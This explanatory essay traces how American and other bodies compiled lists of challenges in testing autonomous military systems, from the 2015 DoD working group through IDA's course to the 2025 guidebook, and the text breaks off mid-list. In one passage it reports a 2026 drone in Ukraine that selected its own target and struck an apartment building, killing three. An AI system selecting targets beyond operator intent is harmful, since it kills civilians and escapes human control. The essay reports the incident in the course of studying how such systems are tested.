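# Challenge Lists for Testing Autonomous Military Systems: How They Were Compiled and What They Share

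## What military testers do and why autonomy disrupts it

Test and evaluation means running a military system under chosen conditions and judging from the data whether it is fit for use. Armed forces developed it for machines that follow an operator's commands or preset rules. An autonomous system is much harder to test because it chooses its own actions in situations that nobody scripted. Since about 2010, defence working groups, test offices and research institutes have published lists of the difficulties. The best documented of these challenge lists are American, and their compilers take American test procedure and vocabulary for granted.

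### From requirement to fielding

Suppose an army wants an anti-tank missile that homes in on a laser spot, which a soldier holds on the target. The army starts with a requirement that the missile hit a moving tank at three kilometres in nine shots out of ten. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), US policy is for developmental testing to begin while officials are still writing the requirements, so that somebody checks whether each one is measurable, testable and achievable. A requirement that the missile "hits reliably" would fail that check. The department concedes that, in practice, test staff have often had very little part in this stage.

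The contractor then builds prototypes, and developmental testing proper begins. Engineers fire the motor on a stand, freeze and heat the seeker, and shoot at targets on an instrumented range. They look for faults and measure progress. A failure at this point is useful because redesign is still fairly cheap.

Much of this work is verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does what its users need in its real setting. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a research plan for testing autonomy, a working group of military laboratories and test centres described verification as asking whether the system was built correctly, and validation as asking whether it is the right solution to the problem. The missile might meet every line of its specification and still fail validation if soldiers under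 fire cannot keep the laser on the tank.

That would come out in operational testing, where ordinary soldiers fire the missile in dust and smoke against crews who hide and manoeuvre. The results inform the decision to field the weapon, which means making it available for real operations rather than tests and exercises. Good test results do not authorise anything by themselves. Testers hand the evidence to a certification board and finally to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage and who accepts whatever risk remains. The usual abbreviation for the whole process is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

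The imaginary missile is an easy case in one respect, which is that the soldier picks the tank.

### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

The 2015 working group acknowledged a "great debate" over terms and chose definitions that suited its purpose. In the group's usage, an automated system runs with little or no operator involvement but performs only the actions its designers gave it, typically well-defined tasks with predetermined responses. A pump that starts when water reaches a float is one example. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment, as a supply vehicle would if it found its own way around a bridge that had just collapsed.

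The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses a slightly different definition, in which autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine that can operate without external control. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which machines learn from data without explicit programming; other branches rely on rules that experts write.

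The two definitions of autonomy differ slightly. The 2015 definition depends on whether the situation is new, and the 2025 one on whether a human has handed over the task. A machine that runs entirely on a very elaborate set of rules falls within the scope of the guidebook, which excludes only automatic systems without complex rules, but a strict reader of the 2015 definition might class it as automation. The difference probably matters little to a tester, since a machine with enough rules will also encounter situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

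The distinction between autonomy and AI matters more, because it determines what a tester measures. AI is a means to an end, and testers can characterise an AI component before anyone has a particular use for it, through measures of performance such as how often a vision program recognises a pedestrian. Autonomy belongs to a whole system on a mission, so testers need measures of effectiveness, such as whether a vehicle delivers its cargo safely and on time. The guidebook's example is an autonomous ground vehicle with a machine-learning component for vision, route-planning software that may consist only of rules, and a further AI component that combines the two and controls when the vehicle brakes and steers. Testers can examine each part separately, much as aircraft engineers test flight controls before installing them. They must then test the assembled vehicle, because some interactions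 appear only there.

Testers must also test the handovers between vehicle and operator. The guidebook's vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals for a remote operator. The operator steers it past the crew, and it then resumes driving itself. A tester has to establish that the vehicle recognises the crew and stops safely, and that the operator can take over in time, none of which can be inferred from a high score for the vision program.

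### The traditional sources of confidence

Developers and commanders have always relied on more than test firings to justify fielding a complex weapon. Their confidence has come from a mixture of exhaustive testing, formal proof, designed experiments, run-time monitors and trained operators. Autonomy weakens all of these, some more than others.

**Exhaustive testing** means trying every input in every state. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 combinations, and a technician can run them all. A device with sixty has more than a billion billion. An autonomous system is much harder to test exhaustively, because its inputs include its surroundings and the people in them, who react to what it does, and because its decisions may also depend on what happened earlier. In the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy, the working group therefore called the testing of all states and inputs "an unachievable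 goal". Its account of existing practice was less consistent. One passage describes current certification as exercising all possible operational situations, while another dismisses as misguided the assumption that anybody tests present-day software exhaustively. The second passage is more believable. Exhaustive testing of software was mostly an ideal even before autonomy arrived, and developers worked through quality steps and checklists that raised their confidence.

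**Formal proof** uses mathematics instead of trials to show that a program meets a requirement. Engineers express both in a formal language, then either prove that the program satisfies the requirement or have a tool search every possible execution for a violation (model checking). Both methods need a precise statement of correct behaviour, which autonomous systems often lack. The working group put this lack of verifiable requirements first among the gaps it identified. Model checking is also hard to scale because the search grows with the number of states. The group still wanted more formal methods, provided that designers used them from the start of a project.

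When testers cannot try everything, **designed experiments** let them choose a few trials that reveal the effects of many factors. Suppose the missile's makers care about range, target speed, temperature, smoke and daylight, each at two settings. That gives 32 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones are enough to estimate the effect of every factor and every pair of factors, assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible. Autonomous software undermines that assumption because its decisions may depend on a combination of several small things. It may also make different decisions under the same settings. The working group concluded that the statistical methods of the time could not produce affordable test plans for non-deterministic autonomous software. A decade later, the department still recommended statistical test design, in adapted form, in its guidebook.

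A **run-time monitor** compares the behaviour of complex software with preset limits while the system operates and, when a limit is about to be crossed, switches to a simpler backup in time to recover. Testers then have to certify only the monitor, the backup and the transition between them. The working group saw this as a way to field systems that no one could test exhaustively. But autonomy also disrupts this method, which needs limits written in advance and a safe state to fall back on. Some limits, such as a minimum altitude, are easy to write, but no comparable number separates a military truck from an ambulance.

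The other methods have implicitly depended on the **trained operator**. Certifiers often assume that a human will compensate for brittleness, the inability of software to cope with errors or new situations. The working group describes the operator of an automated system as its final monitor, kill switch and means of recovery. Autonomy removes that person from continuous control. Jamming may cut the link, contact may be intermittent, and the machine's decisions are harder to understand when the operator does see them. In a 2014 report on civil aviation that the group quotes, the National Research Council wrote that regulators could assess aircraft and crew separately as long as the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence, but can no longer do so once the machine supplies some of it.

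This last loss is the most serious because it makes the others matter more. A gap in test coverage is tolerable if a competent person is there to notice when something goes wrong. Without that person, as the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a policy for autonomous weapons in addition to its ordinary test rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is an internal instruction to the armed services and defence agencies. It is meant to limit the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. It does not ban autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary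 of defence, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It remains autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and may steer the weapon in the final approach. Fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the chosen target likely to be the only one the seeker detects.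 The imaginary laser-guided missile falls outside the directive because the operator guides it by hand.

A drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Both sides in the war routinely use drones that would be semi-autonomous in American terms, because an operator designates the target and software takes over for the last seconds. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Hindustan Times article that draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drones in this attack towards a petrol station with no radio link back. One drone's software then selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and struck an apartment building. A category of object is not a specific target group, so a weapon used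 this way would count as autonomous.

Under these definitions, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target, so even a simple program can make one autonomous. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however sophisticated, but the department's guidebook recommends that testers apply the same principles to autonomous systems that carry no weapons.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They must verify that it allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will complete its engagements within the intended time and area or, if it cannot, will stop or ask for instructions. They also check that test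 plans cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review. Tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

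Several kinds of weapon skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

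The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested, because the directive's requirements for verification, validation, realistic trials and retesting after changes cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The directive sets no pass mark. Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The officials and their testers decide how many trials are needed and of what kind.

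The policy is also under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary until 3 September, 90 days, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. This puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that an update had already been announced and that he saw more continuity than change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured an update over a rewrite but found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the department met its deadline. The Hindustan Times still gave the existing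 definition as US policy in October, and the latest confirmed version is from January 2023. The White House also asked for standardised TEVV methods for national security AI within 120 days, which suggests that the government does not consider the methods settled.

### Who uses a challenge list

A challenge list is a published list of what makes autonomous systems hard to test. Research funders use these lists to decide what to fund. The 2015 working group drew up its four challenges and six gaps for this purpose, and wanted defence research programmes to align with the goals it derived from them. Test planners need something more practical. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists thirteen specific challenges under two overarching ones and includes a matrix that matches challenges to methods, so a planner who recognises a problem can look up what to try. Programme managers can consult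 the same list before they sign a contract, while they can still demand access to the software or rewrite a requirement that nobody could test.

Course designers are a less obvious audience for these lists. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for curricula and certification for the people who test these weapons, and a list of known difficulties is a natural starting point for a syllabus. Readers also differ in what they need from an entry. A funder wants to know which technique is missing, while a manager wants to know what could go wrong with the programme, so lists written for each may name the same difficulty quite differently.

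## How the American lists were compiled, 2010 to 2025

The earliest of the main American lists appeared in the working group's strategy of May 2015. The group could draw on an Air Force forecast, a board of outside advisers and a laboratory study, each of which had treated testing as an obstacle to fielding autonomous systems. A memo from the defence secretary had set off the reorganisation that created the group.

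### The precursors

In 2010, Air Force headquarters published *Technology Horizons*, by the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, on the science and technology that the Air Force would need over the following twenty years. Dahm saw testing as a bottleneck. In a sentence that the working group later quoted, he wrote that engineers could already develop highly autonomous systems, but that without suitable verification and validation methods, nobody could certify more than fairly low levels of autonomy. If he was right, spending on more capable machines would produce systems that stayed in the laboratory, so test methods deserved their own funding.

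The memo came from Robert Gates, then defence secretary, on 19 April 2011. It named autonomy as one of seven priorities for science and technology investment in the budget plan for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. In response, the assistant secretary for research and engineering set up a steering council for each priority, and the department later renamed these councils communities of interest. The autonomy community held a series of meetings, settled on four areas of technical difficulty and gave each one a working group:

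- interaction and collaboration between people and autonomous systems;
- teams of many autonomous systems, at a scale that can grow;
- machine reasoning, perception and intelligence;
- test, evaluation, verification and validation.

The fourth group worked alongside three others that focused on the machines themselves. It took its definitions of automation and autonomy from a strategy the Air Force Research Laboratory issued in December 2013.

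The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, issued *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in July 2012. Its task force, led by Robin Murphy and James Shields, recommended that the under secretary for acquisition create developmental and operational test techniques for the particular problems of autonomy, including training designed to build operators' trust. The task force also observed that the autonomous technology then in service had bypassed the formal test process because the recent wars had created urgent demand for it, so testers had not yet had to certify such a system at the end of its development. The compilers of the early lists were therefore largely predicting what would go wrong in tests that had not taken place, based on what they knew about software and test ranges.

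The Air Force Research Laboratory spent a year studying the certification problem. In *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, Clark, Kearns and colleagues assumed that existing verification and validation techniques would need adapting. They asked how to supplement traditional test methods, and they considered the test workforce as well as new technology. Four of the six authors (Matthew Clark, Kris Kearns, Jim Overholt and Kerianne Gross) are also named as contributors to the working group's strategy, so the study and the group's list are closely related.

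A separate group, the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, first met in April 2014 at the Naval Research Laboratory. Its members hoped to find mathematics that would ease the state-space problem, but they produced a list of open research challenges instead.

### The working group's strategy of 2015

According to the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy, the TEVV working group of the Autonomy Community of Interest identified its challenges at several workshops in fiscal year 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). It ran the workshops jointly with the Air Force laboratory's own group on testing autonomy. But according to the same document, the working group became "fully functional" only in 2014, with representatives from across the department.

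The two dates are compatible if a small founding group held the workshops and a larger group completed the document. The list of contributors supports this explanation, since it separates ten charter members from the rest. If so, some of the member organisations may have joined after the main difficulties had been written down.

Twelve defence organisations had representatives in the group by 2015. Five were research bodies:

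- the Air Force, Army and Naval research laboratories;
- the Office of Naval Research;
- the Army's aviation and missile research centre.

The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges, and the Army's Aberdeen Test Center represented the test community. The others were a Marine Corps intelligence office, a Navy intelligence office, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Naval Sea Systems Command and a joint office for ground robots. Six outside organisations worked with them, including MITRE, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

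The strategy names just over sixty people, and researchers clearly outnumber testers. Only two of the ten charter members came from test or evaluation organisations, and seven of the eighteen people in the next category, "contributor", worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Nobody on the list represents a unit that would use the machines in combat. This membership made sense for a group whose job was to direct research money, but it probably affected what the group noticed. Someone who runs a test range might have put more weight on staffing and schedules.

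The workshops asked what makes autonomy difficult to test, and also what is missing from the existing machinery of systems engineering and testing. The answers to the first question became four challenges:

- state-space explosion (the system can be in far too many states for anyone to search them all);
- unpredictable environments (the system has to work in conditions that nobody has tested, among people and machines that react to it);
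- emergent behaviour (interactions produce consequences that nobody intended);
- human-machine communication (trust depends on handovers and exchanges that testers cannot rehearse in full).

The answers to the second became six gaps. Each begins with the words "lack of" in the original:

- verifiable requirements for autonomous systems;
- standards for modelling, design and interfaces;
- test and evaluation capabilities, meaning ranges, test beds and skills suited to systems that learn;
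- human operators who can be relied on to make up for brittle software;
- verification and validation at run time, once a system is in service;
- reuse of evidence from one certification to the next.

This division is helpful in principle, because a research programme could close a gap, whereas a state space will stay enormous however much anyone spends. The group did not keep to it strictly, though, and introduced the six gaps as further "challenges" in a broader engineering context. Some entries also overlap. The fourth gap and the fourth challenge both concern the operator, and the group wrote that unpredictable environments make the state-space explosion worse. The strategy contains no account of how the participants reduced the discussions from several workshops to these ten entries, or of anything they considered and dropped.

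The group then set five research goals: tools that help people write precise requirements and check that they can be tested; designs that produce evidence of correctness at every stage; ways to accumulate test results from early research through to operational testing; run-time monitoring that predicts bad behaviour and recovers from it; and reusable assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use.

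The group adapted the "V" diagram that engineers commonly use to depict software development to show where the goals belonged in a programme. Design runs down the left side of the V, from requirements to components, and testing runs up the right side, from components to the finished system. Researchers at the Air Force laboratory had proposed adding verification throughout, and the group's version includes verification and validation during and between design activities. The group argued that most test work on an autonomous system should happen before the complete system reaches a test range. It had noticed that testing is hardest on programmes that do the least checking during design, and that few programmes were checking their requirements, architectures and early models.

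The group also described the limits of its list. Many of the entries concern software because learning and adaptive software is the hardest part of an autonomous system to test, even though validation has to consider the whole machine. The group left out autonomous systems for cyber operations but suggested that some of the techniques might carry over to them.

After publication, the group began a roadmap that matched research projects to the challenges. It also had partners in India, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The British defence ministry's science laboratory adopted the strategy as a baseline for its own work, so agreement between American and British lists after 2015 is weaker evidence than it might appear.

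### The workshops of 2015, 2019 and 2022

In August 2015, three months after the strategy appeared, the STAT Center of Excellence ran a two-day workshop on the test and evaluation of autonomous systems. STAT stands for scientific test and analysis techniques, which in practice largely means statistics and the design of experiments. The centre advises defence programmes on how to plan tests with these techniques. The developmental test office of the Department of War (an older name that the Department of Defense now also uses) sponsored the workshop to identify challenges, according to the office's web page *Autonomous Systems*.

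Participants worked from existing documents. They sorted the difficulties into eight unranked areas and looked ten years ahead, to 2025. The organisers already knew the working group's list well because Darryl Ahner of the STAT Center had contributed to the strategy.

This exercise differs from the working group's because of its sponsor and time horizon. A research strategy can include a difficulty because a promising technique needs funding. A test office has to consider what its ranges and staff will face when the systems arrive, and ten years is about as far ahead as it can usefully plan for either. The lack of a ranking makes the result less useful to a manager who has the resources to address only two of the eight areas. But few autonomous systems had been through formal testing by 2015, so participants would have had little evidence for ranking the areas.

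The test office sponsored further workshops in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons learned and best practices, rather than to identify challenges as the first workshop had. Presumably, participants had more experience to report by then, and a new list of challenges was less urgent than information about what had worked.

The STAT Center has continued this collecting through a project called Advancements in Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems, which the same office sponsors. The project gathers practices from the armed forces, from other agencies such as NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and from industry and universities. Its staff also directly help individual programmes that are trying to test autonomous systems, which gives them regular contact with such programmes that the 2015 workshop participants largely lacked.

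### IDA's ten challenges and course CLE002

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation that runs three research centres for the federal government, produced the list that reached test staff as a training course. The list's origin is hard to trace because IDA credits it differently in different documents.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate wrote *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (2018) for a meeting at which American and British officials discussed working together on AI and autonomy. A Pentagon office for information systems and cyber technologies had asked IDA for a summary of academic work on testing. The three authors needed a list of challenges to see which ones academic research was and wasn't addressing. In their summary, they say that commercial, academic and government researchers had identified the challenges.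 In the chapter containing the list, they credit training materials that the Department of Defense was still developing.

A year later, Tate (2019) wrote in a conference briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, that IDA had identified the ten challenges and that its analysis was the basis for the course CLE002.

IDA's researchers probably did the analysis for the course and, in 2018, attributed the unfinished material to their client. David Tate worked on both documents. IDA prepared the 2019 briefing under a contract with the developmental test office for "policy, guidance, and resource analysis", the kind of work that would include preparing a course. The reference to the wider research community also fits this explanation, if IDA drew on other people's work. In any case, the training materials, the 2018 paper and the 2019 briefing contain the same list, so they are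 not three independent sources.

The 2018 paper gives the challenges as a plain sequence from one to ten. By 2019 Tate had sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Challenge | Short gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Instrumenting machine thinking | Seeing enough of the software's internal states to locate a fault |
| Transparency | Linking system performance to autonomous behaviours | Finding out which behaviours made a mission succeed or fail |
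| Transparency | Comparing AI models to reality | Checking that the machine's internal picture of the world suits its mission |
| Training data | Verification and validation of training data | Checking that the examples are representative and correctly labelled |
| Hazards | Elevated safety concerns and asymmetric hazard | Losing the operator's common sense in settings where errors are very costly |
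| Hazards | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Attacks that would trouble a human operator much less |
| Hazards | Emergent behaviour | Unanticipated behaviour in complex surroundings |
| Hazards | Post-fielding changes | Systems that go on changing after testers have finished with them |
| Human-machine interaction | Concept of operations and training as design features | Settling early how people will use the system, because the machine's side of it is part of the design |
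| Human-machine interaction | Human trust | Measuring the attitudes that affect how people work with the machine |

The table uses the 2018 titles. Tate shortened several of them, changing "verification and validation of training data" to "quality of inputs to machine learning". He also invited comments on the list and expected the course to change as the field advanced, so he evidently did not consider the wording final.

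IDA's procedure differed from the workshop method. Tate argued that testers have no need of a formal definition of autonomy, and should look instead for the attributes that make a system's behaviour hard to predict. He named five:

- an exploding state space;
- responses that jump sharply between one test point and the next;
- a lack of transparency;
- behaviour that changes over time;
- emergent behaviour.

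In his view, an autonomous system with none of these attributes poses no new problem of assurance. He traced the attributes to seven capabilities: perception, reasoning, planning, choosing a course of action, learning, self-organising behaviour and teaming with people. IDA then identified ten challenges that these capabilities create for anyone building an assurance case, and matched the challenges to test methods.

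This method has an advantage over collecting opinions at a meeting, since a critic can ask of any entry which capability causes it and which part of the assurance case it damages. But a difficulty that comes from the organisation rather than the machine, such as a shortage of qualified testers, has no obvious place in the scheme. Haugh and his co-authors wrote in their introduction that testing autonomy might call for changes in organisation and process, but they named no such difficulty in their ten titles. IDA was also building on earlier work, since two of Tate's five attributes, state-space explosion and emergent behaviour, had been entries in the working group's list four years earlier.

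CLE002 is a continuing-education module at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who buy and manage weapons for the armed forces. Its full title is "Introduction to Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems", and it opened to students in September 2019. It has seven parts:

1. an introduction, which includes department policy;
2. how autonomous capabilities affect testing;
3. how interaction between people and autonomous systems makes testing harder;
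4. familiar methods that still apply;
5. new methods for the challenges that remain;
6. the resources available to testers;
7. where each challenge falls in the life of an acquisition programme.

The last part is the most practical for a student about to join a programme, because it shows when to expect each kind of problem.

A course can introduce a list to people who never read research papers. Students in this one learned IDA's way of dividing the subject, and some of them probably went on to work on later guidance. The available evidence does not show how many people enrolled.

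Several of the same researchers were also working on the narrower problem of how to judge a machine's decisions during testing. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues set out to develop methods for doing this, and they also began by identifying the main challenges. That interest shows in the list of ten, where the first three entries all concern what happens inside the software. The working group had no separate heading for the problem of seeing inside a machine's reasoning.

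### The guidebook of 2025

The developmental test office announced its guidebook for 2024 and published it in September 2025, signed by its acting director, Orlando Flores. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for independent government test teams, but also hopes to show researchers where the most urgent gaps are. The office intends to revise the guidebook fairly often.

The guidebook lists two overarching challenges, which affect every part of testing, and thirteen specific ones. The first is adapting to developmental testing "as a continuum". Traditionally, each stage of testing follows the last and serves a particular decision, such as whether to begin production. The department now wants to develop and update software continuously, so testers have to supply evidence from the earliest research until well after a system enters service, sometimes for software that changes weekly or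 even daily. They must keep up without losing credibility, and the department acknowledges that speed and quality conflict.

The department attributes the change behind this entry partly to a newer acquisition route for software and partly to its 2023 strategy on data, analytics and AI, which calls for rapid cycles of development and feedback. The challenge comes from how the department has decided to buy software rather than from the nature of the machine, so it would also apply to much ordinary software.

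The second overarching challenge concerns what the American military calls the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). An undersea vehicle observes through its sensors, orients itself by fitting the readings into its model of the world, decides what to do and then acts. Testers have to judge each step separately and also how the steps affect one another, because a delay or a badly calibrated sensor at the first step can distort all the later ones. A vehicle can therefore fail even when each component works on the bench, and testers who give those components ideal inputs will overestimate what the vehicle can do.

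The thirteen specific challenges, in the guidebook's order, are these:

- requirements (descriptions of the desired behaviour that are too broad, too narrow or untestable);
- autonomy infrastructure (the facilities and tools that such tests need);
- personnel (people with the right skills);
- exploitable vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an enemy could use);
- safety (machines that take physical action without human control);
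- ethics (whether the system's conduct is acceptable as well as effective);
- data (its realism, availability, analysis, security and adequacy);
- human-autonomy teaming (models and measures that are still immature);
- black box components (opaque software whose performance outside the tested scenarios is unknown);
- mission evolution (changes in what the system has to do);
- dynamic learning (a system that alters its own algorithm or parameters in service);
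- test adequacy and coverage (how much testing is enough, and of which conditions);
- autonomy integration and interoperability (making the autonomy work with its platform and with other systems).

Each entry follows a standard format that describes the challenge, its details and its risks, then introduces methods that might help. Readers can go straight to the entry that matches their problem. The format also makes all thirteen entries look equally important, and the guidebook does not rank them, just as the 2015 workshop did not rank its eight.

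The guidebook explains only briefly how the office compiled the list, saying that it came from research and from collaboration with "many stakeholders and experts" in the autonomy and test communities. It does not name these people there, describe the research, or explain how they settled disagreements. By comparison, the 2015 strategy has a full list of contributors, with the role and employer of nearly all of them, and IDA at least explained how it reasoned from capability to challenge.

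The department adds that other lists exist, that they describe the challenges differently but overlap with its own, and that the particular titles are not critical so long as they frame the issues adequately. This is sensible for test planners, who need help with a problem whatever it is called. The titles changed even while the office was writing. Its web page, which dates from before publication, gave four examples of the challenges to come: data, safety, design for test and human-machine teaming. Data and safety kept their titles, human-machine teaming became human-autonomy teaming, and "design for test" is not among the thirteen published headings. Lists therefore can't be compared by title alone, because compilers may cover the same difficulty under another title or use the same title for different things.

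### Who drew on whom

The early links are easy to establish because the working group cited its sources. It quoted both *Technology Horizons* and the Defense Science Board to explain why the subject mattered, and cited the board again in its entry on the lack of test capabilities. It also quoted the National Research Council's 2014 report on civil aviation. Another shared source was a policy document, the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. The working group referred to it when arguing for tests that build on earlier results, and Haugh and colleagues quoted its warning about "unanticipated emergent behavior" in their entry on that subject. Emergent behaviour may appear in several lists partly because official policy names it.

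After 2015, the connections between the lists show more often in shared contributors and contracts than in citations. The working group's strategy shares contributors with both the Air Force laboratory's study and the STAT Center. Before IDA's researchers compiled their ten challenges, IDA did a small exploratory study for the working group on how the department might license autonomous agents. Sparrow and Tate are both named on the decision-making study and the 2018 paper, and Sparrow was the technical reviewer of Tate's 2019 briefing. Lenny Truett, who contributed to the 2015 workshop, is one of the two contacts the Department of War lists for questions about the guidebook.

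The most persistent link among the American lists is their sponsor. The Pentagon's research and engineering organisation has commissioned nearly every one since 2013. Its developmental test office, under several names, paid for the workshops of 2015, 2019 and 2022, IDA's 2019 briefing and the STAT Center's continuing project, and then published the guidebook. The working group and the 2018 paper had other sponsors within the same organisation.

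It is less certain how directly the guidebook draws on any one earlier list. IDA's list and the guidebook both use "Exploitable vulnerabilities" as a title, a phrase that two sets of authors might not both choose independently. Both documents also use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for measuring a machine's internal reasoning. Borrowing is the most natural explanation, since the same office sponsored the course and the guidebook, but both terms may have been in common use among testers by 2025.

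The American lists should not count as four or five independent findings, though their connections don't make them wrong. People who work on the same problem for ten years naturally read one another, and a sponsor that wants continuity goes back to the same experts. The working group and the August 2015 workshop were close in time and overlapped in personnel. IDA's list is somewhat more independent because its researchers reasoned from machine capabilities, but they had the earlier vocabulary at hand and worked for a client that had already sponsored a list. The guidebook came last, and its overlap with the others is largely what one would expect from an office that had spent ten years collecting their results.

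## Lists compiled by other bodies

Between 2023 and 2025, the National Academies, an international group of engineers, a Washington think tank and an American aerospace society also published lists. Agreement between the Pentagon's lists and IDA's would be more convincing if compilers with no connection to either organization had named the same difficulties. Of these four compilers, only the engineers' group comes close to being independent of both.

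### The compilers and their ties to the Pentagon

The National Academies, private institutions that advise the United States on science and technology, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* in 2023. The Air Force paid for the study, which its 96th Test Wing and Materiel Command requested to find out whether the service's test centre could rigorously test systems that use AI. The fourteen committee members came mostly from universities and from companies such as NVIDIA, Intel and Raytheon. They first met in April 2022, held a workshop that June, visited Eglin Air Force Base and gathered evidence until early 2023. Independent reviewers then read the draft.

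According to the National Academies, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified ones. The committee therefore had few cases to study and relied heavily on Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, and on commercial practice, particularly in self-driving cars.

The committee also had ties to the earlier lists. Robin Murphy, one of its members, had co-led the Defense Science Board's 2012 task force on autonomy. The committee quoted IDA's David Tate on the purpose of testing, heard from a Pentagon operational test official and cited an Air Force test wing's handbook on autonomy. It still concluded that its sponsor, the Air Force, could not at present incorporate AI successfully. But its members were well-connected advisers hired by the Air Force, so their agreement with the Pentagon's lists is only modest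 evidence.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, has even closer ties to the earlier compilers. An eight-member task force drafted AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), which covers autonomy on board aircraft and spacecraft. The task force cited the working group's 2015 strategy and the Air Force laboratory's study that preceded it. Its leader, Kerianne Hobbs of the Aerospace Corporation, is probably the Kerianne Gross who co-wrote that study and contributed to the strategy. The first name is rare, the subject is the same, and Hobbs wrote her master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, on verification. Another member, Greg Zacharias, is a former chief scientist of the Air Force. Four of the thirteen reviewers the task force thanked worked at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

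*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes eight recommendations to the Department of Defense. One resembles Tate's 2019 argument that the department should identify difficult systems by the characteristics that make them hard to assure, without waiting for a comprehensive definition of autonomy. CNAS could have taken the idea from reading or conversation, or reached it by common sense, so the resemblance does not show how independent CNAS was.

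The fourth list comes from a working group in the robotics society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), with members from industry, universities and government. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's consensus view. Five of the nine authors work in Britain, three in the United States and one in France. They acknowledge funding from NASA and British research funders, and their twelve references include no Pentagon or IDA list.

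In IDA's 2018 paper, Haugh and colleagues thanked Signe Redfield, an IEEE author who works at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and listed private communications with her among their references. They also cited a survey of formal methods co-written by two other IEEE authors, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher. IDA was therefore drawing on these researchers several years before the IEEE paper appeared. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, which first met at Redfield's laboratory in 2014, has almost the same name as the IEEE committee and may be its forerunner.

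None of the four lists is the official view of a government outside the United States. A British government list would be an imperfect test of independence because the defence ministry has used the 2015 strategy. A NATO list would raise a similar doubt because the United States is a member. A list from Chinese military researchers would be more informative because they are unlikely to have shared sponsors or meetings with the American compilers, although they could still have read the published American documents.

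### What the compilers listed

The National Academies committee began with what stays the same, and held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft. It then listed eleven "major differences" between testing AI and testing traditional systems:

- testers cannot draw a clear line between developmental and operational testing;
- developers build the software in small repeated steps, with no single planned sequence;
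- everything depends on data, which may be skewed, corrupted or incomplete;
- systems that go on learning in service need continued testing;
- a model may have to work in settings unlike the one it learned from;
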